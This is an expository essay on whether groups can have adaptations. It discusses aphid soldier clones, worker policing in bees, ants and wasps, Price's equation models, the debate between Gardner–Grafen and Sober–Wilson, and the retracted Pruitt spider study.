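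Another species, *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, divides up the space inside its gall. According to *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid*, soldiers gather around the opening, where they defend the colony, remove waste and probably do most of the repairs. Mature adults, which have the most reproduction ahead of them, stay at the far end. Aphids can also cooperate without soldiers. *Hormaphis betulae* has none, but its young work together to push large masses of honeydew, their sugary waste, out of the gall.

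For a pure clone, the number of soldiers is a problem of allocation, like a plant's division of its resources between thorns and seeds. Suppose a gall produces 100 young and has to survive until some of them can breed:

| Soldiers | Potential breeders | Chance that the gall survives | Expected breeders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.9 | 63 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 |

Having thirty soldiers is the best of these three strategies for the group. It is also best for the inclusive fitness of every aphid in the gall, including the soldiers, because relatedness is 1 and so a clone-mate's offspring counts as much as an aphid's own.

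Inclusive fitness thus allows soldiering to be both an individual and a group adaptation. Sober and Wilson object that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, a rule they call "Williams' Principle". A population of pure clones has no selection within groups, so they would call soldiering a group adaptation only. Gardner and Grafen consider it an individual adaptation too, regardless of where selection occurs. Both views predict the same number of soldiers, so counting soldiers can't settle the disagreement.

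Identical genes are not enough to produce soldiers. Aphids normally reproduce by cloning, yet *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* reports that only 1% of aphid species are social. But the paper also estimates that sociality has arisen at least 17 separate times in aphids, compared with once in ants, one to four times in termites and fewer than 11 times in wasps and bees. Cloning may make sociality easier to evolve, but most clones are probably more like the lone feeders than like a defended gall.

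### Intruders from other clones

All of this assumes that a gall contains only one clone, but Abbot and colleagues found that galls of *Pemphigus obesinymphae* often contain more than one. Many first-stage nymphs leave the gall where they were born and enter others, where they are unrelated to the mother and her daughters. In late August, an average of 41% of the young aphids in a gall had come from another gall.

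To test whether the intruders helped with defence, the researchers put fruit fly larvae into mixed galls. The larvae are harmless to aphids, but the aphids attack them as they would a real predator. After a short time, the researchers took the larvae out with the attackers still attached to see which aphids had joined in. Intruders were less likely to attack than aphids born in the gall, and they put more into their own growth and reproduction.

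Hamilton's rule can explain this difference. If 41% of a gall's occupants are unrelated intruders, an aphid born there has an average relatedness of about 0.59 to its companions. Selection favors risking its life for them if the fitness they gain is more than about 1.7 times the fitness it loses. An intruder's relatedness to the others is near zero unless some of its clone-mates have moved in too, so almost no gain to them would be large enough.

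The study resembles Okasha and Paternotte's imagined change of genes, in that aphids of another genotype end up inside a clonal group and do better by not defending it. The resemblance is incomplete because a nymph that avoids fighting in a stranger's gall might have fought at home, so its selfishness needn't come from a gene for selfishness. The intruders still make within-group selection possible, because a gene that sent more daughters into other galls could spread by exploiting the defenders there, even if it reduced the average output of galls.

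The amount of mixing between clones varies widely. In *Pemphigus spyrothecae*, researchers who trapped migrating aphids in Britain estimated that intruders made up an average of only 0.68% of a gall's occupants, ranging from 0 to 15%. Genetic tests on 277 aphids from 13 Italian galls found an average of 10.4% and a maximum of 59%, and six of the galls contained more than one clone. Gardner and Grafen allow for negligible selection within groups, so their model may be a good approximation for the British galls, but it is a poor one for a gall in which two aphids in five come from elsewhere.

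Abbot (2009), in *On the Evolution of Dispersal and Altruism in Aphids*, found that movement between groups is ubiquitous among gall-forming aphids and inferred that the pressures behind it predate sociality. Soldiers must therefore have evolved in groups that were at least sometimes genetically mixed.

It is unclear how an intruder would know that its companions are unrelated. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* found that when aphids butted one another for feeding sites, relatedness did not affect whom they attacked, how long a contest lasted or who won. According to the paper, there is very little evidence that aphids can tell clone-mates from others in any setting. *Aphid soldiers discriminate between soldiers and non-soldiers*, by Aoki, Kurosu and Stern, reports that in galls of the aphid *Ceratoglyphina bambusae*, soldiers always attacked non-soldiers of their own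 species, whatever gall they came from, and never attacked other soldiers. However, *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* reports that recognition does affect reproduction in pea aphids.

But an intruder may not need to recognize other aphids. A nymph could just behave differently after walking from one gall into another. Defenders that can't recognize intruders would have no easy way to exclude them, which might explain how so many get in.

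Even a gall without intruders is not always genetically uniform. A female aphid has two X chromosomes and produces a son by leaving one out. Dagg explains in *Genetic conflict within aphid clones* that the males of a clone therefore form two sets of brothers with different X chromosomes, and relatedness between the sets is below 1. Genes on the X can then compete within the clone, although the males still share all their other chromosomes.

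## Groups whose members cannot compete for reproduction: honeybees and policing

An aphid clone has no within-group selection because its members carry the same genes. A group of genetically different members can also have none if all its members have the same expected number of offspring, a condition called repression of competition. Gardner and Grafen's examples are fair meiosis, which stops either copy of a gene from gaining at the other's expense, and the honeybee colony, where workers destroy one another's eggs.

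### Equal prospects for unequal genes

If all members of a group have the same expected fitness, their fitness can't covary with their p-scores, whatever genes they carry. The within-group term of Price's equation is therefore zero, and only the covariance between groups remains, as it does for clones.

The four animals used earlier to illustrate Price's equation show how much it matters whether group members can compete for reproduction. In group A, two helpers had six offspring each. In group B, a helper had two and a non-helper had seven. Across both groups, the frequency of the helping gene fell from 0.75 to 0.667. Suppose some rule makes the members of group B share their nine offspring equally, at 4.5 each. Both groups produce the same totals as before, but carriers of the gene now have 16.5 of the 21 offspring, so its frequency rises from 0.75 to 0.786.

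Members must have the same expected number of offspring, but the actual numbers can differ. If the two animals in group B drew lots and the winner had all nine offspring, each would still have an expected 4.5. A group can therefore include sterile members as long as genes don't influence who becomes sterile. Wilson and Sober's earlier verbal model (1989) required the actual numbers to be equal, which ruled out any division of labour in reproduction.

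Four of the six links (I, II, III and V) follow as they do for clones, because they depend only on the covariance between groups.

Link IV is harder, because the best phenotype of a mixed group may require different variants to meet.

Suppose that groups of two form at random and share their offspring equally. An ordinary pair averages 4 offspring per member. A scout and a guard together average 6, because one finds better food and the other protects it, but any other pair that includes a scout or a guard averages 3.9. If scouts and guards each make up one in a thousand of the population, a scout is paired with a guard only one time in a thousand and averages 3.902 offspring. Scouts and guards therefore both decline, and the population remains suboptimal. Link IV fails, and link VI fails with it. Gardner and Grafen conclude that repression of competition only partly justifies treating a group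 as a maximizing agent.

Okasha and Paternotte doubt that link IV separates groups from organisms. Grafen's proof for individuals assumes that for any better phenotype, some genetic variant will produce it, even if this takes simultaneous mutations at several loci. One could equally assume that several members of a group mutate at once, in which case scouts and guards would appear together and link IV would hold. They accept that this assumption may be less plausible for groups, but regard that as an empirical question.

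An asexual animal passes on all its new mutations together, whereas the offspring of a scout and a guard may disperse and have to find partners again. But sexual reproduction also breaks up combinations of genes, so groups and organisms differ only in degree. Twyman and Gardner return to link IV in their 2026 model of insect colonies.

### When the mixed group is the fittest

Okasha and Paternotte have their own objection to the list of four, which concerns link V. They imagine asexual animals of two genotypes, A and B, living in groups of four whose members always have equal fitness. There are only three kinds of group, and the mixed kind does best. With illustrative numbers:

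| Group | Share of groups | Relative fitness | Frequency of A in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | ¼ | 0.8 | 1 |
| AABB | ½ | 1.2 | ½ |
| BBBB | ¼ | 0.8 | 0 |

The average product of fitness and the frequency of A is ¼ × 0.8 + ½ × 1.2 × ½ = ½, which equals the product of their averages. The covariance is therefore zero, and neither gene changes in frequency, even though mixed groups are 50% fitter than the others. This is the group version of the case in which only heterozygotes survive.

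As in that case, link V's claim about scope for selection is false if only "actual" p-scores count and true if all "possible" p-scores count. Clonal groups can't produce this counterexample because none of them is mixed.

Clones are therefore the better candidates for group adaptation on the "actual" reading, while groups with repressed competition are better candidates on the "possible" reading. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the readings, but they note that some biologists would welcome the result of the "possible" reading. Richard Michod, for example, argues that a true higher-level individual must have mechanisms that suppress conflict, and a cluster of identical aphids feeding alone has no such mechanisms.

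They also distinguish equal fitness from repression. Members of a group might just happen to be equally fit, whereas repression is a mechanism that makes them so. The best-studied example is policing in social insects.

### Why a worker would destroy her sister's egg

In bees, ants and wasps, females develop from fertilized eggs and males from unfertilized ones. Workers in many species cannot mate but still have working ovaries, so they can lay unfertilized eggs that become males. The young males in a colony can therefore be a worker's own sons, her brothers (the queen's sons) or her nephews (other workers' sons).

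A worker's relatedness to a brother follows from the chance that he carries a given gene copy of hers. Half of her copies came from her mother, and a brother has a ½ chance of carrying any one of those. The other half came from her father, but a brother has no father, so he inherits none of those copies. Her relatedness to a brother is therefore ½ × ½ = 0.25.

A nephew's relatedness depends on whether his mother is her full sister or her half-sister. Every sperm from a male bee carries his whole set of genes, so full sisters have all their paternal genes in common. This makes a full sister's son related to her by 0.375, compared with 0.125 for a half-sister's son. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers, a fraction 1/n of a worker's sisters are full sisters, and her average relatedness to a nephew is:

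0.125 + 0.25/n

| Queen's mates (n) | Own son | Brother | Average nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If a worker eats another worker's egg and the colony rears one of the queen's sons instead, she replaces a nephew with a brother. The worker loses by this if the queen has mated with one male, breaks even if the queen has mated with two, and gains if the queen has mated with more, so selection can favour policing on relatedness alone. However many times the queen has mated, a worker's own son is worth more to her than a nephew or a brother. She would do best to lay eggs herself while her sisters' eggs are destroyed, but her sisters have the same incentive to destroy hers.

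Honeybee queens mate with many males, which made the honeybee an obvious species to check for worker policing. Ratnieks and Visscher first demonstrated it in 1989, reporting in *Worker policing in the honey bee* that workers selectively remove eggs laid by other workers. Biologists later found similar behaviour in other honeybee species and in the common wasp, whose queens also mate several times.

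Policing can be thorough. When researchers gave worker-laid eggs to groups of *Camponotus floridanus* ant workers, at most 4% of the eggs survived for 24 hours. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports that the response also depended on experience. After nine weeks of exposure to worker-laid eggs, the ants let 76.7% of them survive, compared with 24.0% in groups that had received queen-laid eggs and 17.9% in groups that had received none. The workers apparently spare eggs that are familiar to them. Selection can favour policing even if workers don't assess relatedness, as long as the eggs they destroy are usually worker-laid.

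Effective policing also reduces workers' incentive to lay eggs. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly be eaten gives up useful work for almost no chance of producing a son. *When resistance is useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) uses this to explain why, in many species, very few workers try to reproduce.

Where relatedness doesn't favour policing, workers can produce far more of the males. In the tropical bumblebee *Bombus wilmattae*, they produced about 85% of the males, and up to eight workers in a colony had sons. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that relatedness among workers was not significantly below 0.5 in any colony. Relatedness favours policing only below that value, which corresponds to a queen with two mates, since the average relatedness among workers is 0.25 + 0.5/n, where n is the number of mates.

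### Relatedness or efficiency?

A second explanation is that colonies do badly when workers reproduce. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, point out that workers who lay eggs and fight over dominance have less time to forage or tend the brood. Workers might also lay more male eggs than the colony can rear, or replace the queen's female eggs with their own male ones.

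Such losses can favor policing even when the queen has mated only once. Suppose a large colony rears 50 young queens and 50 males. A worker is related to the young queens by 0.75, so if the males are her brothers, the brood is worth 50 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.25 = 50 to her. If the males are her nephews, it is worth 56.25. But if worker reproduction shrank the whole brood by more than about 11%, she would be better off with brothers.

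If relatedness drives policing, workers should produce most of the males in colonies with a single queen that has mated once, and very few where the queen has mated many times. If efficiency drives it, the number of mates shouldn't matter.

Hammond and Keller collected genetic data on the parentage of males in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps). Workers produced less than a tenth of the males in 72% of the species. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they still produced less than a tenth of the males. After controlling for shared ancestry, they found no significant association between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced (p = 0.13), and the slight trend was opposite to the predicted one. They also cite the European hornet, whose queens mate once. Relatedness predicts that its workers should rear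 one another's sons, but they police one another and the queen produces all the males.

The test was better at showing that efficiency matters than at ruling out relatedness. It left only seven species in which relatedness didn't favour workers' sons, and some of these were closely related to each other, so there were even fewer independent comparisons. Hammond and Keller themselves say that kin structure may act together with efficiency. One wasp in their survey, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, is hard to explain without relatedness, because its workers police only in colonies where the queen has mated more than once.

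Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a survey of about 90 species. *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) reports that colonies rear workers' sons 100 times less in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Lecture slides from the University of Sussex give the p-value for the comparison as 0.0000000001. With nearly twice as many species, the survey is much stronger evidence that relatedness affects policing. Something like efficiency is still needed to explain the hornets and the many other species in which workers could gain from rearing nephews but mostly don't.

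*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared how many workers try to reproduce in the honeybee and nine species of wasp, all with a single queen. Fewer workers reproduced in species where policing destroyed worker-laid eggs more effectively. A pattern that strong would arise by chance about once in 25,000 times (p = 0.00004).

A larger share of workers reproduced in the species with higher relatedness (p = 0.004, or 0.04 after allowing for shared ancestry). If workers gave up reproduction voluntarily to help their kin, we would expect the opposite. The pattern makes sense if workers hold back because of policing, since low relatedness gives them more reason to police each other. Ten species is a small sample, and this second result is only modest evidence after allowing for ancestry, but both results favour coercion over voluntary restraint.

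Gardner and Grafen argue that policing represses competition in honeybee colonies almost completely, so most of a colony's visible traits can be understood as optimizing its fitness. This is a reasonable description of the workers, almost none of whom have sons. It is less clear how the description applies to the queen, because policing makes the workers equal to one another but not to her, and the 2009 model has no separate class for queens.

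### Whether policing is itself a group adaptation

Gardner and Grafen explain policing as an adaptation of individual workers, who favour their closer relatives whether or not this is best for the colony. They reject the view that it is an adaptation of the colony, as an immune system is an adaptation of the body. In their theory, a group has adaptations of its own only once selection within it has stopped. Policing stops that selection, so it is a cause of group adaptation and can't also be a consequence.

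Sober and Wilson reply that this confuses group selection with one of its possible products, since group selection can occur in a group that isn't yet a superorganism. Suppose that punishing cheats benefits the group but gives punishers lower fitness than other members of their group. Punishment can then spread only if groups with punishers outproduce groups without them. If it becomes nearly universal in this way, Sober and Wilson call it a group adaptation.

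The philosopher Ellen Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, finds that the two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Both accept Price's division of selection into selection within and between groups, and the principle that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. They disagree about how much selection within groups is compatible with group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen allow none, or a negligible amount in practice, while Sober and Wilson require only that selection between groups be stronger than selection within them.

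As a result, they put the same events in a different order. For Gardner and Grafen, policing comes first and makes the group a superorganism, which can then evolve adaptations. For Sober and Wilson, a group can evolve adaptations such as policing while its members still compete. The group becomes an organism later, if its members also come to work together as a functional whole. Clarke thinks both accounts are consistent and that no fact could settle the choice between them.

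Sober and Wilson have also objected that the mechanisms that limit conflict can't just be a coincidence. Clarke replies that Gardner and Grafen don't need a coincidence, because relatedness already explains why a worker would eat her sisters' eggs: she is more closely related, on average, to her brothers than to her sisters' sons. Clarke uses Birch's phrase "crane of coercion" for this process, in which conflict inside the colony produces the policing that suppresses it.

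Clarke is less satisfied with other parts of each position. Sober and Wilson allow groups to have adaptations without being organisms, which leaves little use for the concept of an organism. Gardner and Grafen say that adaptations always belong to individuals, which seems to conflict with their view that some groups have them too. Clarke suggests that they use "individual selection" sometimes to mean selection among members of the same group and sometimes to mean all selection on individuals, whatever groups they belong to. Only the second kind continues when competition within groups stops.

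She also explains why the stricter standard is useful. When biologists study the evolution of pigs, they can count each pig once and ignore its cells, because the cells hardly compete and what is good for the pig is good for them. If groups of pigs evolved effective policing, biologists could count each group once in the same way. They could not do this if selection between groups were merely stronger than selection within them.

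Evidence on relatedness and efficiency affects whether policing counts as a group adaptation under Sober and Wilson's looser definition, though no fact settles which definition to use. If workers police only to exchange nephews for brothers, one for one, colonies with policing rear no more offspring than colonies without it. There is then no group selection for policing, so it isn't a group adaptation even under the looser definition. The hornet is a better candidate because its workers give up nephews for less closely related brothers, so selection presumably favors policing only because it makes the colony more productive. Both relatedness and productivity could have favored policing in honeybees, but the surveys don't measure how much each contributed.

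The order of events is also disputed. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, discusses Jacobus Boomsma's argument that colonies became superorganisms when their workers became a permanent caste, in families founded by a queen who had mated with only one male. Multiple mating came later, and so did the policing that it favours. If Boomsma is right, policing can't have turned honeybee colonies into superorganisms, though it elaborated them afterwards. Bourke gives policing a larger role. He thinks resolving conflicts allowed colonies to grow, and that larger colonies made it harder for each worker to reproduce, which led to greater differences between queens and workers.

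## Groups of partial relatives: why they have no single maximand

Most animal groups are neither clonal nor well policed. Their members share some genes but also compete to breed, so selection acts both between and within groups, the two terms of Price's equation. Gardner and Grafen report that none of the six links holds in general for such groups. A simple model of shared effort shows why the links fail.

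### A model of shared effort

Suppose that each member of a group puts some effort, x, into a common task such as guarding the nest. This costs it cx²/2 offspring, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. The benefit depends on the group's mean effort, and every member gets the same share, however little it contributed:

fitness = 1 + b × (group's mean effort) − cx²/2

The 1 is the number of offspring a member would have if nobody made any effort. If all members give the same effort x, each has 1 + bx − cx²/2 offspring, which is highest at the group optimum, x = b/c.

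Now suppose a gene makes its carrier give slightly more effort, by an amount d. The carrier loses cxd offspring, and the group gains bd, which its N members share equally. Hamilton's rule weights this gain by r, the carrier's average relatedness to the group. The average includes the carrier itself, with a relatedness of 1, because it also gets a share. In a group of four whose members are related to one another by ⅓, r is (1 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓)/4 = ½. In a large family of full siblings, r is also close to ½.

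The gene spreads if rbd is greater than cxd. Effort therefore rises when it is below rb/c and falls when it is above, and the population settles at:

x = rb/c

With b = c = 2, the results are:

| Relatedness within the group (r) | Stable effort | Offspring per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.44 |

At r = 0.5, the members give half the effort that would be best for the group. They still get three-quarters of the possible benefit, because the last units of effort take away almost as much as they add.

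### How the links fail

Suppose again that b = c = 2 and r = ½, and that every member gives the optimal effort of 1 and has two offspring. Carriers of a rare variant give only ½. On average, half of a carrier's group also carries the variant, counting the carrier itself, so the group's mean effort is 0.75. The carrier has 1 + 1.5 − 0.25 = 2.25 offspring, which is more than two, so the variant spreads. Link II fails because this happens even though every group was optimal.

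If every member gives ½, each has 1.75 offspring. A rare variant that gives 1 lives in groups with a mean effort of 0.75, so it has only 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5 offspring. Any other change in effort also lowers a carrier's fitness. The groups are all equally suboptimal and no variant can spread, so link IV fails. Link VI fails too, because under it the population's stability would imply that its groups were optimal.

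For link V, suppose that half the population gives full effort (1) and half gives half effort (½), in these groups:

| Group | Share of groups | Offspring of a full-effort member | Offspring of a half-effort member | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All full effort | ¼ | 2 | – | 2 |
| Half of each | ½ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.875 |
| All half effort | ¼ | – | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Groups with more full-effort members do better, which alone would raise the frequency of the gene for full effort from 0.5 to 0.517. The frequency instead falls to 0.467, because half-effort members do so much better than full-effort members in the mixed groups.

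If all the groups are mixed, they all average 1.875 offspring and are equally suboptimal. According to link III, gene frequencies should then stay the same, but the frequency of the gene for full effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in one generation.

Link I always holds in the effort model, because a group there is optimal only if all its members give the same effort, and then they all have the same fitness. But link I fails in a model where the best possible group is a forager with one offspring and a nest guard with three. If every group is such a pair, every group is optimal, yet the frequency of the gene for guarding rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

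### What each member maximizes

Inclusive fitness accounts for the half effort. A member that gives effort x adds rbx − cx²/2 to its inclusive fitness. With the numbers above this is x − x², which is highest at x = ½, whatever the other members do. The effects of different members add up, as Grafen's proof for individuals requires. So in a population that is stable at half the group optimum, each individual is maximizing its own inclusive fitness.

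But the members do not all have the same goal. In a large sibling family, a sibling's costs count for half as much to a member as its own, and so do the benefits to the rest of the family. The two halves cancel, so the member does best if each sibling gives b/c, the full group optimum, while it gives half that much itself. The members would all agree on how much each should give only if r = 1.

For groups like these, Gardner and Grafen think it is safer to treat social adaptations as belonging to individuals.

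### Why equal fitness is necessary

In their appendix, Gardner and Grafen say only that the links are "not proven" for the general model. Okasha and Paternotte's result for clones on the "possible" reading is stronger and applies to any kind of group. If the members of even one group differ in fitness, at least one of links I, III and V is false.

The proof again scores members 1 if their fitness is above their group's average and 0 otherwise. This score covaries positively with fitness in any group whose members differ in fitness, and the covariance is zero in the other groups. The within-group term of Price's equation is therefore positive.

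Every population falls into one of three cases. If all the groups are optimal, they have the same fitness, so the between-group term is zero. The within-group term still changes the score, which contradicts link I. If the groups are all equally suboptimal, the same reasoning contradicts link III. If the groups differ in fitness, link V is wrong because it equates the change with the between-group covariance alone and omits the within-group term.

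Equal fitness within every group is therefore necessary for the links. Okasha and Paternotte argue that it is also sufficient, though its sufficiency depends on their view that link IV is as defensible for groups as for organisms. If they are right, links I, III and V imply the other links on Gardner and Grafen's list.

Equal fitness guarantees the links only if it holds in the mixed groups that new variants create as well as in existing groups. When every member in the effort model gives ½, all have the same fitness, yet link IV fails because the equality disappears as soon as a variant enters a group and gives a different amount. Fair meiosis and complete policing would ensure equal fitness in both kinds of group, but members merely happening to behave alike would not.

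### Majority selection and the superorganism continuum

Sober and Wilson's looser standard is that group selection must have "dominated" a trait's evolution. To apply it, they define the group optimum as what would evolve under group selection alone, and the individual optimum as what would evolve if selection acted only within groups. A trait at or near the group optimum is a group adaptation, one near the individual optimum is an individual adaptation, and one in the middle is a compromise. They leave open what else to call a compromise, and they admit that the boundaries are vague. Population geneticists accept similar vagueness when they say that selection dominates random drift, or that drift dominates selection.

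In the effort model, the individual optimum on this definition is zero, because members of a group share the benefit equally and those that give least always do best within the group. The group optimum is b/c. The stable effort is rb/c, which is a fraction r of the way from the individual optimum to the group optimum. Effort at r = 0.5 is a compromise between the two, while effort at r = 0.95 would presumably be a group adaptation.

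Gardner and Grafen group this view with Reeve and Hölldobler's *The emergence of a superorganism through intergroup competition* (2007). They call it the "superorganism continuum" approach, because it treats being a superorganism as a matter of degree. They object mainly to setting the lower end of the scale, the individual optimum, at zero, which assumes that individual adaptations are for outdoing one's group mates. If individual adaptations are for inclusive fitness, the individual optimum is rb/c, which is where the population settles. On this account, the half effort is entirely an individual adaptation, not partly a group adaptation.

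They also accuse the other side of a "logical error" in believing that group adaptation emerges from multilevel selection even when selection within groups continues. Sober and Wilson find the charge ambiguous. They agree that it would be an error to think this always happens, but they claim only that it sometimes does, because altruism can spread to almost everyone despite some selection against it within groups.

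Sober and Wilson object to inclusive fitness because, if every social trait that evolves counts as serving the individual, then even altruism is self-interest, and we can no longer say that what is good for the group is bad for the individual. This is partly a fair point about the word "individual", since a member's effort does reduce its personal output relative to its group mates. But inclusive fitness can still describe a conflict of interest, which in the effort model is the gap between rb/c and b/c.

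The word "dominated" causes a different problem. If a population starts at zero effort, selection between groups outweighs selection within them until effort reaches rb/c. If it starts at full effort, selection within groups is stronger until effort falls to the same point. The same behaviour could then count as a group adaptation or an individual one, depending on where the population began. Sober and Wilson might accept this, because they define adaptation by a trait's history, but a biologist who studied only the settled population couldn't tell which kind of adaptation it was.

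Gardner and Grafen's distinction between group optimality and group adaptation doesn't depend on the starting point. Foster's measure of optimality gives 1.75/2 = 0.875 for groups that have settled at r = 0.5, and 0.995 for those at r = 0.9. A population of clones that has so far evolved an effort of only 0.2 scores 0.68. The clones' effort is still a group adaptation, because selection is optimizing it for the group but has not finished. In the other populations, selection has finished short of the group optimum.

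But the r = 0.9 population is awkward for both sides. Gardner and Grafen tolerate negligible selection within groups but don't say how much is negligible, so in practice their boundary is vague too. They would still draw it much closer to r = 1 than Sober and Wilson would.

### The search for an inclusive fitness for groups

The argument so far takes the group's reproductive success as the maximand, but a different maximand might work better. Gardner and Grafen point out that the theory of individual adaptation once had a similar problem. Altruism contradicted the idea that individuals maximize their own number of offspring, and Hamilton solved this by making inclusive fitness the maximand instead. Richard Dawkins suggested in 1982 that a group selectionist might define an inclusive fitness for groups. Gardner and Grafen think the search for a new group maximand should be a priority for anyone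 who wants to defend group adaptation more widely.

One candidate for the maximand is the average inclusive fitness of a group's members. In the effort model, it is highest at rb/c, as it should be. In the mixed population in the table above, it correctly predicts that the gene for full effort will decline, but it predicts only half the actual decline. Dividing the average by r corrects this.

This works for one trait in one simple model. If some genes have a different relatedness within the group, as mitochondrial genes often do, the maximand for those genes is different. The candidate maximand is also just an average of what the members are separately maximizing, so it is hardly a goal of the group itself.

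On the "possible" reading, no quantity assigned to whole groups can pass link V when group members differ in fitness. If each individual's p-score is its own fitness minus its group's average fitness, the population mean of the score will rise, because the fitter members of each group have higher scores. But every group's average score is zero, so the score has no covariance with any quantity that varies only between groups, and no group-level maximand can predict the rise.

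An inclusive fitness for groups would therefore have to apply to a restricted set of p-scores. That wouldn't rule it out, because ordinary inclusive fitness also uses a value of relatedness that is right for only some genes. Sober and Wilson say of Dawkins's suggestion that if inclusive fitness is really a way of keeping track of gene survival, it gives us no reason to regard individuals rather than groups as the units of adaptation.

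### The retracted spider study

In 2014, Jonathan Pruitt and Charles Goodnight claimed in *Nature* to have found a group adaptation in wild spiders. The journal retracted their paper, *Site-specific group selection drives locally adapted group compositions*, on 23 March 2023, according to the University of Vermont, where Goodnight worked.

The paper was about *Anelosimus studiosus*, a small spider that lives in shared webs along rivers in Tennessee and Georgia. Females are either docile or aggressive. Pruitt and Goodnight reported that where food was plentiful, small colonies were mostly docile and larger ones had more aggressive females, and the reverse where food was scarce. They said that colonies with the ratio typical of their site survived better, and that colonies with a disturbed ratio restored it over several generations. Colonies that researchers moved to a new site supposedly rebuilt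 the ratio that suited their old one, even when that ratio caused them to die out.

Pruitt and Goodnight presented this as evidence against the view that group selection can produce group adaptation only in clonal groups. Gardner's *Group selection versus group adaptation* (2015) replied that their conclusion was unfounded and came from a conceptual misunderstanding. Gardner objected to the inference, whether or not the data were sound. If a colony's ratio affects its success, selection between colonies can act on the ratio, but that doesn't show that selection within colonies has stopped or that the ratio evolved to maximize the colony's success. Even a perfect ratio would not have contradicted the theorem, because groups can reach an optimum without the links holding. Other critics said the results were just as consistent with selection on individuals.

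A hearings committee at McMaster University, where Pruitt later held a research chair, concluded that the additional results presented in *Nature* "never occurred and were simply fabricated", according to the university's *Research Integrity*. It found that fourteen months was too short for the experiments and analysis, that the reported timeline didn't fit the spiders' annual life cycle, and that some of the methods were misleading and unreliable. Goodnight, who has since died, was not implicated. According to Retraction Watch's *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023), 15 of Pruitt's papers had been retracted.

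The retraction also affects a later paper, *Ecology and multilevel selection explain aggression in spider colonies*, which made the case that biologists should move from abstract arguments to real systems and used this study as its test case. The paper's models might still be right, but the spider data can no longer support them.

Besides the work on the spiders, Kramer and Meunier cite several other laboratory and field studies in which populations responded to group selection. But they regard the further claim that group selection produces group adaptation as highly controversial.

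Poultry breeding is a clearer case of a response to group selection. According to the University of Vermont, breeders get better results by selecting whole cages of hens for their total egg production than by selecting the best individual layers. All the birds in a productive cage get to breed, whichever of them laid the eggs. If they breed equally, cage-mates have the same reproductive prospects, which is the condition Okasha and Paternotte found necessary. The breeder imposes this condition and also chooses the maximand, total egg production.

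## Insect colonies in which only the queen reproduces

Gardner and Grafen's 2009 model can include sterile members only if every member had the same expected number of offspring when it was counted. This excludes an ant colony whose queen is already laying eggs when her sterile workers hatch. Twyman and Gardner therefore built a model in which queens and workers are separate classes from the start. They found that all six links hold in this model, even though only the queen reproduces.

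### Counting members by reproductive value

Each colony in the new model has one queen and N workers, and only the queen reproduces. If a colony has 99 workers, a plain average of its members' p-scores would be almost entirely the workers', although none of them will pass on a gene. Twyman and Gardner instead weight each class by its reproductive value, which is the probability that a gene picked at random in the distant future descends from that class today. If a tenth of those genes came from workers, the values would be 0.9 for queens and 0.1 for workers. Sterile workers contribute nothing, so the values are 1 and 0:

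colony p-score = 1 × queen's p-score + 0 × workers' average p-score

The colony's p-score and reproductive success are therefore the queen's. Because only she reproduces, she has no competitors within the colony, and Price's equation reduces to the covariance between colonies.

This is consistent with Okasha and Paternotte's proof that the links can't all hold, on the "possible" reading, when members of a group differ in fitness, because their proof gives every member the same weight. The score it uses would here be 1 for queens and 0 for workers. With equal weights, the average score in a colony of one queen and 99 workers starts at 0.01, and selection raises it. If members are instead weighted by reproductive value, the average starts at 1 and stays there, because only the queen contributes to future gene frequencies.

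These weights apply only after each individual has become a queen or a worker. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, include caste fate among the conflicts found in social insects. A gene that made a larva more likely to become a queen could spread even if it left colonies short of workers. The model leaves out this conflict because it takes place among larvae, between one count of the population and the next.

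### Queen control, worker control and shared control

Twyman and Gardner consider three possibilities for whose genes determine the colony's phenotype. Under queen control, only the queen's genes determine it. The workers are then like an extension of her body, and the argument is the same as Grafen's for a single organism. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic and don't consider it realistic.

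Under worker control, the workers' genes determine how well the colony does, but only the queen's genes reach the next generation. The change in the mean p-score is then a product of three quantities:

change = effect of workers' genes on colony fitness × relatedness of workers to queen × variance of queens' p-scores

Relatedness here measures how closely the workers' p-scores follow their own queen's. Suppose half the queens carry a gene that has an effect only in workers. A colony's fitness rises linearly with the fraction of its workers that carry the gene, from 0.8 if none do to 1.2 if all do.

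| Relatedness of workers to queen | Workers with the gene, if the queen has it | Workers with the gene, if she does not | Fitness of the two kinds of colony | Change in the gene's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.2 and 0.8 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 1.1 and 0.9 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 1.02 and 0.98 | +0.01 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 and 1 | 0 |

In the last row, some colonies may still happen to have more workers with the gene and do better. But their queens are no more likely than others to carry it, so its frequency doesn't change. Link V holds only trivially here, since the predicted change and the actual change are both zero. Twyman and Gardner compare this to heterozygote advantage, where fitness also varies without changing gene frequencies.

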